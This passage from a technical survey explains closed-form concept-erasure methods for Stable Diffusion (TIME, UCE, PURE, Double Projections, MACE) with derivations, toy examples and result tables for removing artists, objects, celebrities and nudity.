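For the main test, Orgad and colleagues wrote 147 edits, each with five related prompts that should change and five neighbouring prompts that should not. They discarded 43 because unedited SD 1.4 could not reliably draw the new attribute even when prompted for it. They applied each remaining edit to a fresh copy of the model, generated 24 images per prompt, and used CLIP to classify each image by which of two descriptions fitted it better, such as "a dog" or "a green dog". The right-hand column shows the original model's results when the prompt states the attribute wherever the edit should apply, which is roughly the best an edit could do.

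| | Unedited model | After TIME | Attribute written in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficacy | 10.5% | 88.1% | 98.1% |
| Generality | 12.3% | 69.0% | 94.7% |
| Specificity | 90.1% | 68.3% | 90.1% |

The edit nearly always works for the prompt it was computed from. It also works in about two thirds of the images for related prompts, but it spoils more than a fifth of the images for neighbouring prompts.

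Discarding the 43 difficult cases somewhat inflates the results in the first two rows. TIME can only redirect a word to something the model already draws well. Across edits, its success correlated with the unedited model's success at drawing the attribute on request (0.73). This restriction matters less for erasure, where the anchor is usually something easy to draw, such as "art" or "sky".

The loss of specificity is more serious, and it grows with the number of edits. Orgad and colleagues also combined 82 of their edits in one solution by adding all the pairs to the same sums, with $\lambda$ raised to 1,000. Efficacy and generality were still 89% and 75%, but specificity fell to 47%. The researchers left this problem to later work.

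### UCE: naming what should stay

Gandikota and colleagues replaced the general penalty with a list. Let $E$ be the set of embeddings to edit and $P$ the preserve set. UCE minimises

$$L(W) = \sum_{c_i \in E} \| W c_i - v_i^* \|_2^2 + \sum_{c_j \in P} \| W c_j - W^{\text{old}} c_j \|_2^2$$

The sum over $E$ is TIME's erasure error. The sum over $P$ is the preservation error, which is zero if every listed concept produces exactly the output it had before. The derivation runs as it did for TIME. Setting the derivative to zero gives

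$$\sum_{c_i \in E} (W c_i - v_i^*)\, c_i^\top + \sum_{c_j \in P} (W c_j - W^{\text{old}} c_j)\, c_j^\top = 0$$

and collecting the terms in $W$ gives

$$W = \Big( W^{\text{old}} G_P + \sum_{c_i \in E} v_i^* c_i^\top \Big) \big( G_P + G_E \big)^{-1}$$

where $G_E$ and $G_P$ are the sums of the outer products $c\,c^\top$ over all embeddings $c$ in $E$ and in $P$.

Only the desired outputs $v_i^*$ change between uses. To erase an artist's style, Gandikota and colleagues set them to the output for "art". To erase nudity, they use the output for the empty prompt, and to balance the gender or race of people in a profession, they add multiples of attribute embeddings. If a name has several tokens, UCE matches the last token of the target to the last token of the anchor, because the two prompts no longer share words to pair. A single solution can make all these edits at once, because each concept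 only adds a term to the sums.

TIME is a special case. Suppose the preserve set contains no real concepts, only the 768 canonical directions of the embedding space, each multiplied by $\sqrt{\lambda}$. The canonical direction $e_j$ has a 1 in position $j$ and 0 everywhere else, so $We_j$ is the $j$-th column of $W$. The preservation error then adds up the squared changes in all the columns:

$$\sum_{j=1}^{768} \| W \sqrt{\lambda}\, e_j - W^{\text{old}} \sqrt{\lambda}\, e_j \|_2^2 = \lambda\, \| W - W^{\text{old}} \|_F^2$$

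This is TIME's regulariser. In the solution, the outer products $\lambda e_j e_j^\top$ sum to $\lambda I$, and UCE's formula becomes TIME's. TIME therefore preserves 768 artificial inputs that correspond to no word, and weights them equally.

The connection with MEMIT, the language-model method, appears when we solve for the change in the weights. Call the bracket under the inverse $A$. Subtracting $W^{\text{old}}A$ from both sides cancels every term that involves a preserved concept, except inside $A$ itself:

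$$W - W^{\text{old}} = \left( \sum_{c_i \in E} (v_i^* - W^{\text{old}} c_i)\, c_i^\top \right) A^{-1}, \qquad A = C_0 + \sum_{c_i \in E} c_i c_i^\top$$

Meng and colleagues derived the same expression. The matrix $C_0$ describes the inputs whose outputs should stay the same. MEMIT estimates it from a large sample of ordinary text, UCE sums the outer products of a list the editor has written, and TIME uses $\lambda I$. Gandikota and colleagues interpret TIME's identity matrix as a stand-in for the model's whole vocabulary of concepts. This stand-in would be accurate only if the embeddings of those concepts were spread evenly in every direction.

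The preserve set affects the edit only through $A^{-1}$, which has the same role as $C^{-1}$ in ROME. With a single target, UCE moves an embedding $x$ in proportion to $c^\top A^{-1} x$, while TIME moves it in proportion to $c^\top x$.

### When the printed inverse does not exist

UCE's formula as printed uses the inverse of a matrix $A$, which may not exist. In SD 1.4, $A$ has 768 rows and columns, and each listed embedding can raise its rank by at most one. If the editor lists fewer than 768 embeddings, or many that are weighted sums of others, some direction $x$ is perpendicular to all of them, so $Ax = 0$ and $A$ has no inverse. For example, an edit that redirects "garbage truck" and preserves nothing has a matrix of rank one.

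In such a case the objective has infinitely many minima, because its value doesn't depend on how the matrix acts on directions perpendicular to all the listed inputs. Replacing the inverse with the pseudoinverse in the printed formula for $W$ would be a mistake, because the resulting matrix would map every input in those directions to zero and so delete the model's response to it. Making the same replacement in the formula for $W - W^{\text{old}}$ is safe, because it leaves the model's response to those inputs unchanged.

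In their appendix Gandikota and colleagues get round the problem by adding the canonical directions to the preserve set after all, which puts a multiple of the identity into $A$ and guarantees an inverse. *Empty SPACE* writes UCE with this addition in the objective from the start:

$$L(W) = L_E(W) + \lambda_1 L_P(W) + \lambda_2 \| W - W^{\text{old}} \|_F^2$$

Here $L_E$ is the erasure error and $L_P$ the preservation error, while $\lambda_1$ weights the preserve set and $\lambda_2$ weights the regulariser. Software such as Vision Unlearning's *vision_unlearning.unlearner.uce_sd_erase*, a module adapted from the original UCE code, follows this version. The user sets an `erase_scale`, a `preserve_scale` and a `lamb`, evidently the weights of the three terms. *Closed-Form Concept Erasure via Double Projections* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) still gives the shorter formula, without the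 regulariser, and anyone who implements it from there with a short list of concepts will get a matrix that has no inverse.

UCE uses TIME's objective with a preserve set added. When the preserve set is empty, the two formulas are identical, although the methods may still differ in which tokens they pair.

### An example in two dimensions

In a small example, each embedding has two numbers and $W^{\text{old}}$ is the identity matrix, so each embedding is its own output. The target is $c = (1, 0)$ and the anchor is $(0, 1)$. A neighbouring concept, $p = (0.6, 0.8)$, should stay unchanged.

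TIME with $\lambda = 0.1$ gives

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 0.1 & 0 \\ 1 & 0.1 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 1.1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.1 \end{pmatrix}^{-1} \approx \begin{pmatrix} 0.09 & 0 \\ 0.91 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The edit moves the target to about $(0.09, 0.91)$, about eleven twelfths of the way to the anchor, and the neighbour to about $(0.05, 1.35)$. The neighbour loses nearly all of its first component, although the edit was not meant to change it.

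UCE with $p$ in the preserve set, and no regulariser, gives

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 0.36 & 0.48 \\ 1.48 & 0.64 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 1.36 & 0.48 \\ 0.48 & 0.64 \end{pmatrix}^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0.75 \\ 1 & 0.25 \end{pmatrix}$$

This matrix sends the target exactly to $(0, 1)$ and leaves $p$ exactly at $(0.6, 0.8)$. The inverse exists because $c$ and $p$ together span the plane. But the vector $(0, 1)$, which is not on any list, moves to $(0.75, 0.25)$. TIME left this vector unchanged because it is perpendicular to the target.

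In this example the unlisted vector happens to be the anchor. After the edit, "airplane" would produce the old output for "sky" while "sky" itself produced something else. The obvious remedy is to add the anchor to the preserve set, but a matrix with two columns cannot satisfy three independent demands, and the result is a compromise in which none of them holds exactly. The table gives the outputs for each version, including UCE with a regulariser of 0.1:

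| Edit | Target, should be (0, 1) | Neighbour, should be (0.6, 0.8) | Anchor, should be (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TIME, $\lambda = 0.1$ | (0.09, 0.91) | (0.05, 1.35) | (0, 1) |
| UCE preserving the neighbour | (0, 1) | (0.6, 0.8) | (0.75, 0.25) |
| The same with $\lambda = 0.1$ | (0.13, 0.87) | (0.53, 0.87) | (0.56, 0.44) |
| UCE preserving neighbour and anchor | (0.18, 0.82) | (0.30, 1.10) | (0.24, 0.76) |

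Putting a concept in the preserve set therefore doesn't guarantee that its output stays the same. Zhang and colleagues compare the edit to fitting a line through scattered points, where the best line need not pass through any of them. They prove that, for an edit with one target, if $c^\top A^{-1}p$ is at least some positive fraction of $c^\top A^{-1}c$, then the output for the preserved concept $p$ moves at least that fraction of the distance the target's output moves. In the last row of the table the fraction is $0.30/0.82$, so the neighbour's output moves 37% as far as the target's, even though the neighbour is in the preserve set.

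Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) go further in *SPEED*, arguing that this kind of least squares always leaves some preservation error. The second row of the table is an artificial counterexample, with two independent embeddings and no regulariser. Real edits nearly always include the regulariser, and the lists can be long enough for the embeddings to depend on one another. To avoid this error, both papers forbid any change to the preserved outputs, whereas UCE only penalises such changes.

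How much an edit changes unlisted concepts depends on which concepts are listed. In two dimensions, an edit has so little freedom that holding one vector fixed forces another to move. In 768 dimensions, artists' names presumably share many directions, so preserving some should help protect others. Gandikota and colleagues tested this by erasing ten random artists, preserving a varying number of others, and measuring how much images changed for 100 artists on neither list. They found almost no interference when they preserved 500 or more artists.

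### Ten object classes

Gandikota and colleagues tested object removal on Imagenette, a set of ten easily distinguished classes from the ImageNet collection of labelled photographs. They erased one class at a time, starting from the original model each time, then generated 500 images for every class and counted how many a ResNet-50 classifier recognised. They compared the results with those of ESD-u, which fine-tunes the layers outside cross-attention.

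| Erased class | Recognised before | After UCE | After ESD-u |
|---|---|---|---|
| Church | 73.8% | 8.4% | 54.2% |
| Garbage truck | 85.4% | 14.8% | 10.4% |
| Parachute | 98.0% | 1.4% | 23.8% |
| French horn | 99.6% | 0.0% | 0.4% |
| Average of all ten | 78.2% | 2.6% | 12.6% |
| Average for the nine other classes | 78.2% | 79.8% | 63.2% |

ESD-u tended to remove a church's crosses and tinted windows but leave the building, whereas UCE removed the building as well. UCE also did less harm in this test. Recognition of the other classes fell after only one of its ten edits (for "chain saw", from 79.6% to 76.1%) and rose slightly after the rest. Nothing in the formula would make golf balls more recognisable after parachutes are removed, so these small rises are best read as no measurable damage.

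Erasing all ten classes in one edit reduced recognition to 4.0%. The CLIP score on COCO captions fell from 31.32 to 31.02, which suggests that ordinary prompts still worked.

Gandikota and colleagues ran the object tests without a preserve set to see how much an edit interferes with other concepts when none are protected. With the preserve set empty, UCE's formula is the same as TIME's, and only the regulariser makes the inverse possible. The results are therefore good evidence for redirecting a concept by least squares, but no evidence for the preserve term that UCE adds.

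The test is also easy. A tench (a freshwater fish) has little in common with a gas pump, so erasing one class was unlikely to damage the other nine. The prompts also didn't include synonyms. When Lu and colleagues tested UCE on the airplane class, synonyms still produced an airplane about half the time.

### Nudity

For nudity, however, ESD-u outperformed the closed-form edit. Gandikota and colleagues tested their edit of "nudity" on the 4,703 prompts of I2P (Inappropriate Image Prompts), a collection meant to provoke unsafe images. Compared with the original model, NudeNet classified 49% fewer images as nude after their edit and 64% fewer after ESD-u.

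ESD-x, which trains only the cross-attention layers, did about as well as UCE. Gandikota and colleagues attribute this to the layers being edited. The best evidence is the two ESD variants, which share a training method but differ in which weights they change. Editing only cross-attention removed less nudity, whether the new weights came from a formula or from gradient descent.

The algebra suggests why the same approach worked so well on churches and parachutes. Each object prompt named its class using the words that the edit had redirected. But a prompt can lead to a nude image without the word "nudity" or anything close to it. If the prompt's embedding overlaps little with those of the edited words, the edited projections produce almost the same output as before. The edit also leaves the layers that draw the body unchanged. ESD-u changes those layers, so it can suppress the image however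 the prompt is worded. However, this also causes larger changes to everything else, as its higher LPIPS distance on COCO captions shows.

If the shortfall comes from wording, listing more words should reduce it. Gandikota and colleagues also edited about twenty sensitive terms from I2P together, including "nudity", "sexual", "bodily fluids" and "blood". In this setting, they report a larger reduction in nude images for UCE than for ESD-u. In another model, they removed nudity and artists' styles and also balanced the gender of professions. The reduction there was 58%, compared with 49% for editing "nudity" alone. They do not separate the effects of the added edits, so part of the gain may come from a general change in how the model draws people.

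The derivation requires only that a matrix multiply the text embeddings, so it does not depend on the details of SD 1.4. *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (June 2026) still uses UCE as a baseline because, as the paper notes, the formula fits any architecture with linear cross-attention projections.

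## Choosing how to represent the concept and what replaces it

TIME and UCE both require the user to choose the vectors that represent the target concept and the anchor whose outputs will replace the target's. The formula fits whatever inputs it is given, so if the vectors miss part of the concept, or the anchor still looks like it, the error can be close to zero while the model still generates the target.

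### Which tokens represent the target

UCE represents each concept by one embedding, that of the last token in its name. This usually works for artists, because the embedding of "Gogh" in "Van Gogh" also reflects the word before it. Zhang and colleagues found that it can fail for objects with two-word names. They used UCE to erase ten object classes from SD 1.4, one at a time. A classifier still recognised the target in 56% of images for "golf ball" and 12% for "cassette player", compared with an average of 1.25% for the other eight classes. According to them, UCE replaced "ball" with the anchor "sphere" but left "golf" unchanged, so the model in effect received "golf sphere" and drew a golf ball.

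The anchor probably contributed too. With the same last-token rule, Gandikota and colleagues reduced golf ball recognition from 97.4% to 0.8%. They do not state which anchor they used for objects, but the difference could be due to an anchor that resembles a golf ball less than a sphere does.

One remedy is to edit every token in the name. Zhang and colleagues report that this lowered recognition from 12.0% to 2.0%. They attribute these figures to "golf ball", but 12.0% is their main result for "cassette player", so the figures probably belong to that class. Editing every token can also affect other prompts that share some of the words. A CLIP embedding never reflects later words, so "golf" has the same embedding in "a photo of a golf ball" as in "a photo of a golf course". Any edit to that vector affects both prompts, and no preserve set can protect one while the other is edited.

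As Orgad and colleagues state it, TIME's rule of pairing shared tokens would also include the end token and the padding, which UCE ignores. But the rule needs prompts with words in common, such as "a pack of roses" and "a pack of blue roses", which share four. With "Van Gogh" and "art", only the start token, end token and padding would match. Lu and colleagues designed MACE partly to deal with residual information, the traces of the target in the embeddings of other tokens.

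### Prompt templates

TIME's three prompt templates cover some of the embeddings a name can have after different words, but their benefit depends on $\lambda$. At the default of 0.1, they raised generality by about eight points. At 0.01, they raised it by only half a point, from 64.6% to 65.1%, and lowered specificity from 68.0% to 62.3%.

Part of the effect comes from weighting, because four nearly identical versions of a pair count about four times in the erasure error. This is much like dividing $\lambda$ by four, and it matters most when $\lambda$ is large. At $\lambda = 10{,}000$, templates raised generality from 37.0% to 49.3%.

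### PURE: recording the layer's output instead

Templates still represent the concept only through text embeddings. PURE (Projection in U-Net Rendering for Erasure) instead records the outputs of the cross-attention layers while the model generates the concept. *Concept Unlearning via Cross-Attention Activation Projection for Diffusion Models* introduces the method as PURE. Moon, Jun and colleagues (2026) describe it in full, under the name CASE, in *Concept Unlearning via Cross-Attention Activation Subspaces in Diffusion Models*.

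1. The user writes six short prompts that name the target. For a painter these are the name alone and phrases such as "painting by" and "style of" followed by the name. The retain prompts apply the same six templates to nine related concepts, which makes 54. (Moon and colleagues call both sets "anchors", although nothing replaces the target in this method.)
2. The unedited model runs each prompt from 10 random latents, for 10 denoising steps each. At every step, the software records the output $O$ of each cross-attention layer and averages it over all positions in the image. This gives 600 vectors per layer for the target and 5,400 for the retained concepts.
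3. For each layer, a singular value decomposition finds the main directions of the 600 target vectors and keeps enough of them to account for 95% of the variance. With these directions as the columns of $U_F$, the matrix $P_F = U_F U_F^\top$ projects any vector onto the forget subspace. The retained vectors give $P_R$ in the same way.
4. The edit should remove the forget subspace but leave the retain subspace alone. Removing the forget subspace outright would be the matrix $I - P_F$. Among all matrices that leave the retain subspace unchanged, the closest to this one is

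$$E = I - P_F\,(I - P_R)$$

5. Multiplying the original weights by $E$ builds the change into the model, so generating an image takes no longer than before:

$$W_k \leftarrow E\,W_k, \qquad W_v \leftarrow E\,W_v$$

For a vector in the retain subspace, $I - P_R$ gives zero, so $E$ changes nothing. A vector perpendicular to that subspace loses its whole forget component. If the two subspaces overlap, some of the target survives. Suppose the forget direction is $(1, 0)$ and the retain direction is $(0.6, 0.8)$. Then

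$$E = \begin{pmatrix} 0.36 & 0.48 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

which leaves $(0.6, 0.8)$ as it was and shrinks $(1, 0)$ to $(0.36, 0)$. The surviving fraction is the square of the overlap, 0.6.

Because of where $E$ is applied, PURE removes particular directions from the output, whichever words produced them, whereas UCE changes the output for particular input embeddings. In principle, PURE therefore also covers prompts that never name the concept. The recorded vectors are weighted averages of attention values, so their directions are meaningful for $W_v$. Attention keys serve a different purpose, and the derivation doesn't show why the same directions should matter for $W_k$.

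Unlike TIME and UCE, PURE has to run the U-Net. With the default settings, it takes 6,000 denoising steps, the same number as generating 120 ordinary images.

### How well PURE works on other phrasings

Moon and colleagues first tested whether the recorded directions can be used to recognise a concept in unfamiliar prompts. They trained a simple classifier on the template prompts, once using text embeddings and once using layer outputs, then applied it to more natural prompts for the same concepts. It recognised 12.0% of these prompts from text embeddings and 65.8% from layer outputs. With only six recorded vectors instead of 600, it still recognised 64.3%, so the gain does not come from having more data. However, Moon and colleagues do not report how often the classifier wrongly recognised the target in other prompts, and a classifier that labels prompts as the target too readily would also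 score well on this measure.

Tests on generated images are more convincing. The target remained in 39.2% of images when the researchers built the edit from text embeddings, compared with 13.9% when they built the same kind of edit from layer outputs. The two edits preserved other concepts about equally well (61.3% and 60.6%). The layer outputs have to come from the whole denoising process. When they came from only a single step per run, the target remained in 74.1% of images, about as often as in the unedited model.

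The main comparison uses Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 10,000 prompts per target. Each table cell gives the percentage of images that still show the target, then the percentage of images from related prompts in which a detector finds the right concept. For nudity, the second percentage refers to concepts with similar CLIP embeddings. CURE, another closed-form method, also removes a subspace but builds it from text embeddings.

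| Target | Unedited | UCE | CURE | PURE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three painters | 65.5 / 63.6 | 37.2 / 14.0 | 42.7 / 58.7 | 20.7 / 60.1 |
| Three cartoon characters | 85.5 / 66.3 | 1.1 / 48.2 | 46.3 / 58.3 | 7.7 / 59.8 |
| Three celebrities | 68.5 / 62.1 | 0.2 / 47.4 | 48.2 / 58.9 | 10.2 / 60.7 |
| Nudity | 37.7 / 60.9 | 19.6 / 57.1 | 26.3 / 57.4 | 1.6 / 40.2 |

In all four categories, PURE has the best combined score, which also accounts for image quality and adversarial prompts. But UCE is better for someone who mainly wants to remove a celebrity's face, which remained in 0.2% of images with UCE and 10.2% with PURE.

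There is less evidence on prompts that never name the concept. *Concept Unlearning via Cross-Attention Activation Projection for Diffusion Models* claims that such paraphrases consistently bypass edits based on text embeddings, and that PURE makes this significantly less common. The 10,000 prompts vary in phrasing, but Moon and colleagues do not say that the prompts omit the concept's name. UCE's results suggest that most include it, because UCE left a cartoon character in only 1.1% of images, which would be unlikely if most prompts were paraphrases that consistently bypass such edits.

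The nudity experiment comes closer to a real test. On 1,000 adversarial prompts designed to recover the concept, the detector found nudity in 2.7% of images after PURE and 42.7% after UCE. But for this target, Moon and colleagues built the forget subspace from 50 natural prompts instead of six templates, and used no retain prompts. The result therefore reflects a broader description of the concept as well as the use of layer outputs, and it came with the lower retention shown in the table.

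For the cartoon character Pikachu, replacing the six templates with natural prompts improved removal for both the text-based subspace and the one based on layer outputs. As the number of prompts grew from 6 to 50, the text-based edit removed more of the target but damaged other characters more, while the edit based on layer outputs preserved them better. The editing prompts came from the same collection as the test prompts, so both edits may look better here than they would on other prompts.

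### How far away the anchor should be

PURE deletes directions and needs no anchor. In the least-squares methods, the anchor determines both what the model draws in place of the target and how much the weights change. For one target $c$ and anchor $c^*$, the size of UCE's weight change is

$$\|\Delta W\|_F = \|W^{\text{old}}(c^* - c)\|\,\|A^{-1}c\|$$

Only the first factor, the distance between the original outputs for the anchor and the target, depends on the anchor. Choosing an anchor at half this distance halves the change to the weights and the resulting shift in every other concept's output.

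The drawback is that a successful edit makes the target behave like the anchor. Take the target $(1, 0)$ and let $W^{\text{old}}$ be the identity. Moving the anchor from $(0, 1)$ to $(0.8, 0.6)$ reduces its distance from the target from 1.41 to 0.63, but the edited output still has 80% of the target's original first component. At the extreme, redirecting "airplane" to "jet" would need a small change but would leave the airplane in the picture.

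A generic word such as "art" is a good replacement for a painter's name because it names the medium without any particular style. For objects, Zhang and colleagues used replacements suggested by ChatGPT. Some were related things, such as "bus" for a garbage truck and "temple" for a church, while others only had a similar shape, such as "cucumber" for a tench. The empty prompt suits a concept with no obvious substitute, such as nudity, and leaves the other words in the prompt to determine the image.

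### Projecting the target onto safe concepts

Zhang and colleagues also propose computing the anchor. Their method, Double Projections, begins with a list of safe concepts, whose embeddings form the columns of a matrix $S$, and takes the point in their span that lies closest to the target:

$$c^* = S\,(S^\top S)^{+} S^\top c$$

The anchor $c^*$ is then a weighted sum of the safe concepts and need not correspond to any word. Adding a safe concept can bring $c^*$ closer to $c$ but never farther away, so a larger list tends to reduce the weight change. A reduction is not guaranteed, because the size of the change depends on the distance after multiplication by $W^{\text{old}}$. A second projection keeps the weight change from affecting the preserve set.

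A long list of safe concepts can again put the anchor too close to the target. Let the target be $(2, 2, 1)/3$, a vector of length one. If the only safe direction is $(1, 0, 0)$, the projection is 0.75 away from the target. Adding $(0, 1, 0)$ reduces the distance to 0.33, and adding $(0, 0, 1)$ reduces it to zero, so the anchor equals the target and the edit does nothing. Even if each concept on the list is harmless, their weighted sum may still describe a church.

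The one experiment on this question found the opposite. On FLUX, a newer image generator, Zhang and colleagues erased "church" using either "factory" alone or the span of "tower" and "factory". Recognition of churches fell to 12% with the single anchor and 3% with the span, while the average loss for other classes was 0.3 and 0.1 percentage points, respectively. Two safe concepts are far too few to reconstruct most targets, so this does not settle what a long list would do. All their main results use a single anchor, for which they skip the projection.

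### Searching for an anchor by training

Bui, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, let the anchor vary during the edit. Their method, Adaptive Guided Erasure, trains the model's weights instead of solving for them. The training objective penalises the edited model for responding to the target differently from how the original model responded to the anchor, and for changing its response to the anchor itself. While training minimises this objective, an inner search looks for the anchor that maximises it, in order to find the concept most sensitive to the edit, usually one closely related to the target. Because a single word may not fit a complex concept, the search adjusts continuous weights over many candidate concepts. The resulting anchor is a mixture, as in Double Projections, but is found by optimisation instead of a formula.

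In the tests by Zhang and colleagues, this search had no clear advantage over UCE with fixed anchors. Across ten objects in SD 1.4, it left 9.6% of targets recognisable and reduced accuracy on other classes by 5.6 points, compared with 7.8% and 6.7 points for UCE. Across five painters, the corresponding figures were 17.2% and 6.7 points for the search and 14.5% and 1.1 points for UCE. The two methods differ in much more than their anchors, so the comparison cannot show whether a searched anchor would improve a closed-form edit.

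### A painter and a golf ball

A reasonable starting point for removing Van Gogh's style is to take the last token of his name in each of the six templates and use the original output for "art" as the desired output for all of them. Using "post-impressionist painting" as the anchor instead would need a smaller change but might keep the brushwork. One way to decide is to generate images from each candidate anchor with the unedited model and count how many a classifier attributes to Van Gogh. Even an edit that fits its anchor perfectly is unlikely to get a much lower count.

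Other painters belong in the preserve set. Zhang and colleagues found that erasing Van Gogh with UCE lowered accuracy on other painters by only 0.8 points, but when Moon and colleagues did the same, recognition of nine other painters fell from 63.3% to 9.7%. The two studies used different prompts and classifiers, but a gap this large suggests that they also gave the formula different inputs.

For "golf ball", the last token is still the better one to edit first. The embedding of "ball" already reflects "golf", so an edit can treat it differently from the "ball" in "tennis ball", which can go into the preserve set. Editing "golf" as well would also alter golf courses and golf clubs. The anchor needs testing alongside the unedited word "golf". If the unedited model draws a golf ball for "a photo of a golf sphere", then "sphere" is too close, and a less similar object is a better anchor even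 though it requires a larger change to the weights.

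## Removing traces from neighbouring words: MACE

Editing either word of "golf ball" leaves residual information in the end token and the padding, and Lu and colleagues designed MACE to remove it. MACE combines closed-form editing with training. It solves a least-squares problem, trains a small addition to the weights for each concept, and then solves a second least-squares problem.

### What the end token carries

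Lu and colleagues took a prompt for a puppy and replaced the text embedding of "puppy" with that of the final end token. SD 1.4 still drew a puppy, and the same swap worked for other objects. In these images, the attention maps of the remaining words showed the object's outline. The words before "puppy" can't carry information about it, because CLIP's mask stops them from attending to later words. Their maps can show the outline only because the queries come from an image in which a puppy is already forming. The information about the puppy must come from the end tokens.

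Li, van de Weijer and colleagues (2024), in *Get What You Want, Not What You Don't*, found the same thing with the prompt "a man without glasses", for which Stable Diffusion usually draws glasses. Setting only the embedding of "glasses" or only the end-token embeddings to zero did not remove the glasses. Setting both to zero did, but often changed other parts of the picture too. They show this with example images, not counts. They also found that the end tokens largely repeat one another. Across 100 images, they could replace the end-token embeddings, about 70 vectors per prompt, with a matrix of average rank 8 and get almost the same picture. According to *STEDiff* (2026), though, later end tokens grow less similar to the first, and do so faster in complex prompts.

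In *TRCE*, Chen, Guo and colleagues (2025) measured how much the choice of token affects an edit. They wrote 300 prompts with sexual content, paired them with safe versions such as "a person wearing clothes", and applied the least-squares formula to different tokens. They tested each edit on the 931 I2P prompts tagged "sexual" and on four sets of adversarial prompts. The table shows how often NudeNet detected nudity.

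| Tokens edited | I2P prompts | Adversarial prompts, average |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword only | 22.8% | 53.09% |
| First end token only | 5.05% | 9.79% |
| Both | 6.34% | 10.27% |

The unedited model scored 34.69% on the I2P prompts. Editing a single end token was therefore far more effective than editing the keyword, and editing the keyword as well brought no further benefit. The test favours editing the end token, because many of these prompts imply nudity without using the keywords. A keyword edit can also do better than 22.8%, since UCE scored 8.16% in the same paper.

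### Stage one: the words around the target

MACE's first stage compares two prompts that differ only in the target, such as "the airplane over the city" and "the sky over the city". It changes the key and value projections so that "city" in the first prompt produces the attention key and value it would have had in the second. With $N$ for the embeddings of the neighbouring tokens, $c_i^*$ for the same token beside the anchor and $P$ for the preserve set, the objective for each matrix is

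$$\min_{W'} \sum_{c_i \in N} \| W' c_i - W^{\text{old}} c_i^* \|_2^2 + \lambda_1 \sum_{c_j \in P} \| W' c_j - W^{\text{old}} c_j \|_2^2$$

MACE combines TIME's pairing of shared tokens with UCE's preserve set, and the solution is UCE's formula with a weight $\lambda_1$ on the preserve terms. The first "the" has the same embedding in both prompts, so its pair requires no change, and only pairs for tokens after "airplane" can require one.

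The pairs leave out the target itself because changing its key and value could affect other concepts that share a word with it, such as Bill Murray when the target is Bill Clinton.

For the preserve set, Lu and colleagues use embeddings from COCO captions, which they compute once and store. Users can add their own list with a separate weight, $\lambda_3$. COCO captions mention airplanes and cats, so preserving them would protect some of the objects to be erased. When erasing objects, they therefore replace the captions with TIME's regulariser.

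### Stage two: one LoRA per concept

The second stage removes what the target's own token contributes. It uses LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a way of fine-tuning a large matrix by training two thin ones whose product is added to it:

$$\hat{W} = W' + \Delta W, \qquad \Delta W = B D$$

If $B$ has $r$ columns and $D$ has $r$ rows, the change has rank at most $r$. MACE uses $r = 1$. The smallest key projections in SD 1.4 have 320 rows and 768 columns, so a rank-1 change to one of them has 1,088 numbers to train instead of 245,760. The change is then a single outer product, as in ROME, but MACE finds it by gradient descent instead of with a formula.

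For each target, the unedited model draws eight pictures, and a segmentation tool called Grounded-SAM marks the region that the target occupies. The training adds noise to a picture, passes it through the model from stage one, and records how strongly each position attends to the target's tokens. Let $M^{i}_{t,l}$ be the attention map of token $i$ at timestep $t$ in layer $l$, and let $R$ be a mask that is 1 inside the marked region and 0 outside. The training minimises

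$$\sum_{i \in S} \sum_{l} \| M^{i}_{t,l} \odot R \|_F^2$$

where $S$ contains the target's tokens and $\odot$ multiplies the two maps entry by entry. When the loss is zero, no position in the region attends to the target's name.

The attention weights at each position must still add up to one, so any weight the name loses goes to other tokens. Without stage one, much of that weight could go to end tokens that still describe the target, so in theory the two stages complement each other.

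Training lasts only 50 gradient steps per concept, and it concentrates on the later part of denoising. Lu and colleagues argue that the early steps form a vague face that could belong to anyone, and that the identity appears only after a turning point. Training on the early steps to remove Paul Walker might therefore damage Paul Wesley too. SD 1.4 counts its timesteps down from 1,000 (pure noise) to 0, and MACE draws the training timesteps from the density

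$$\xi(t) = \frac{1}{Z}\Big(\sigma\big(0.05\,(t - 200)\big) - \sigma\big(0.05\,(t - 400)\big)\Big)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $Z$ makes the total probability one. About 86% of the draws fall between 200 and 400, which corresponds roughly to steps 31 to 40 of a 50-step generation.

The finished matrices give the same keys and values at every denoising step, so the edit applies throughout, and the sampling affects only what the training optimises for. Chen and colleagues made the opposite choice for sexual content. After their closed-form edit, they fine-tuned the model on the first half of denoising, to steer the picture away from nudity before the details appear. They trained only layers that process the image, so the new key and value projections did not change.

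### Stage three: merging the LoRAs

Removing 100 people produces 100 LoRAs for each matrix. Adding them all to $W'$ with weights that sum to one makes each LoRA also act on everyone else's name. Averaging may make this worse, because whatever the 100 changes have in common, such as weaker attention to any person's name, stays at full strength, while the parts specific to one person shrink to a hundredth of their size.

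MACE instead looks for one matrix that reproduces what each LoRA does to its own concept. With $T_i$ for the embeddings from prompts that name concept $i$, it minimises

$$\sum_{i=1}^{q} \sum_{c \in T_i} \| W^* c - (W' + \Delta W_i)\, c \|_2^2 + \lambda_2 \sum_{c_j \in P} \| W^* c_j - W^{\text{old}} c_j \|_2^2$$

This is the same problem as UCE's, except that the desired outputs come from trained LoRA modules rather than an anchor prompt. The sum does not include a LoRA's effect on other names. The preserve terms use the original matrix, so this stage can also undo some of the damage from stage one. The solution replaces the old matrices, so the final model is no larger than SD 1.4.

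For 100 concepts, the procedure requires generating and segmenting 800 images and running 5,000 gradient steps. That is still little training, but much more work than solving a formula once.

### One hundred celebrities

For their main test, Lu and colleagues chose 200 celebrities whom SD 1.4 draws recognisably, and erased 100 of them with "a person" as the anchor. They generated 25 images of each of the 200, using five prompts such as "a sketch of" and "an oil painting of" followed by the name, and counted how many the GIPHY detector identified correctly. They also ran versions of MACE without some of its parts:

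| Version | Erased people recognised | Retained people recognised | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 96.48% | 93.88% | 6.79% |
| Stage one only | 67.79% | 85.05% | 46.72% |
| With LoRAs, merged by weighted sum | 0.08% | 32.16% | 48.66% |
| With LoRAs, merged by formula | 18.70% | 61.78% | 70.21% |
| Full method, with late-step sampling | 4.31% | 84.56% | 89.78% |

The full method erases nearly all the targeted people and keeps most of the others, including Bill Murray. However, the people it keeps were in the preserve set, so the 84.56% does not measure how the method affects celebrities outside that set.

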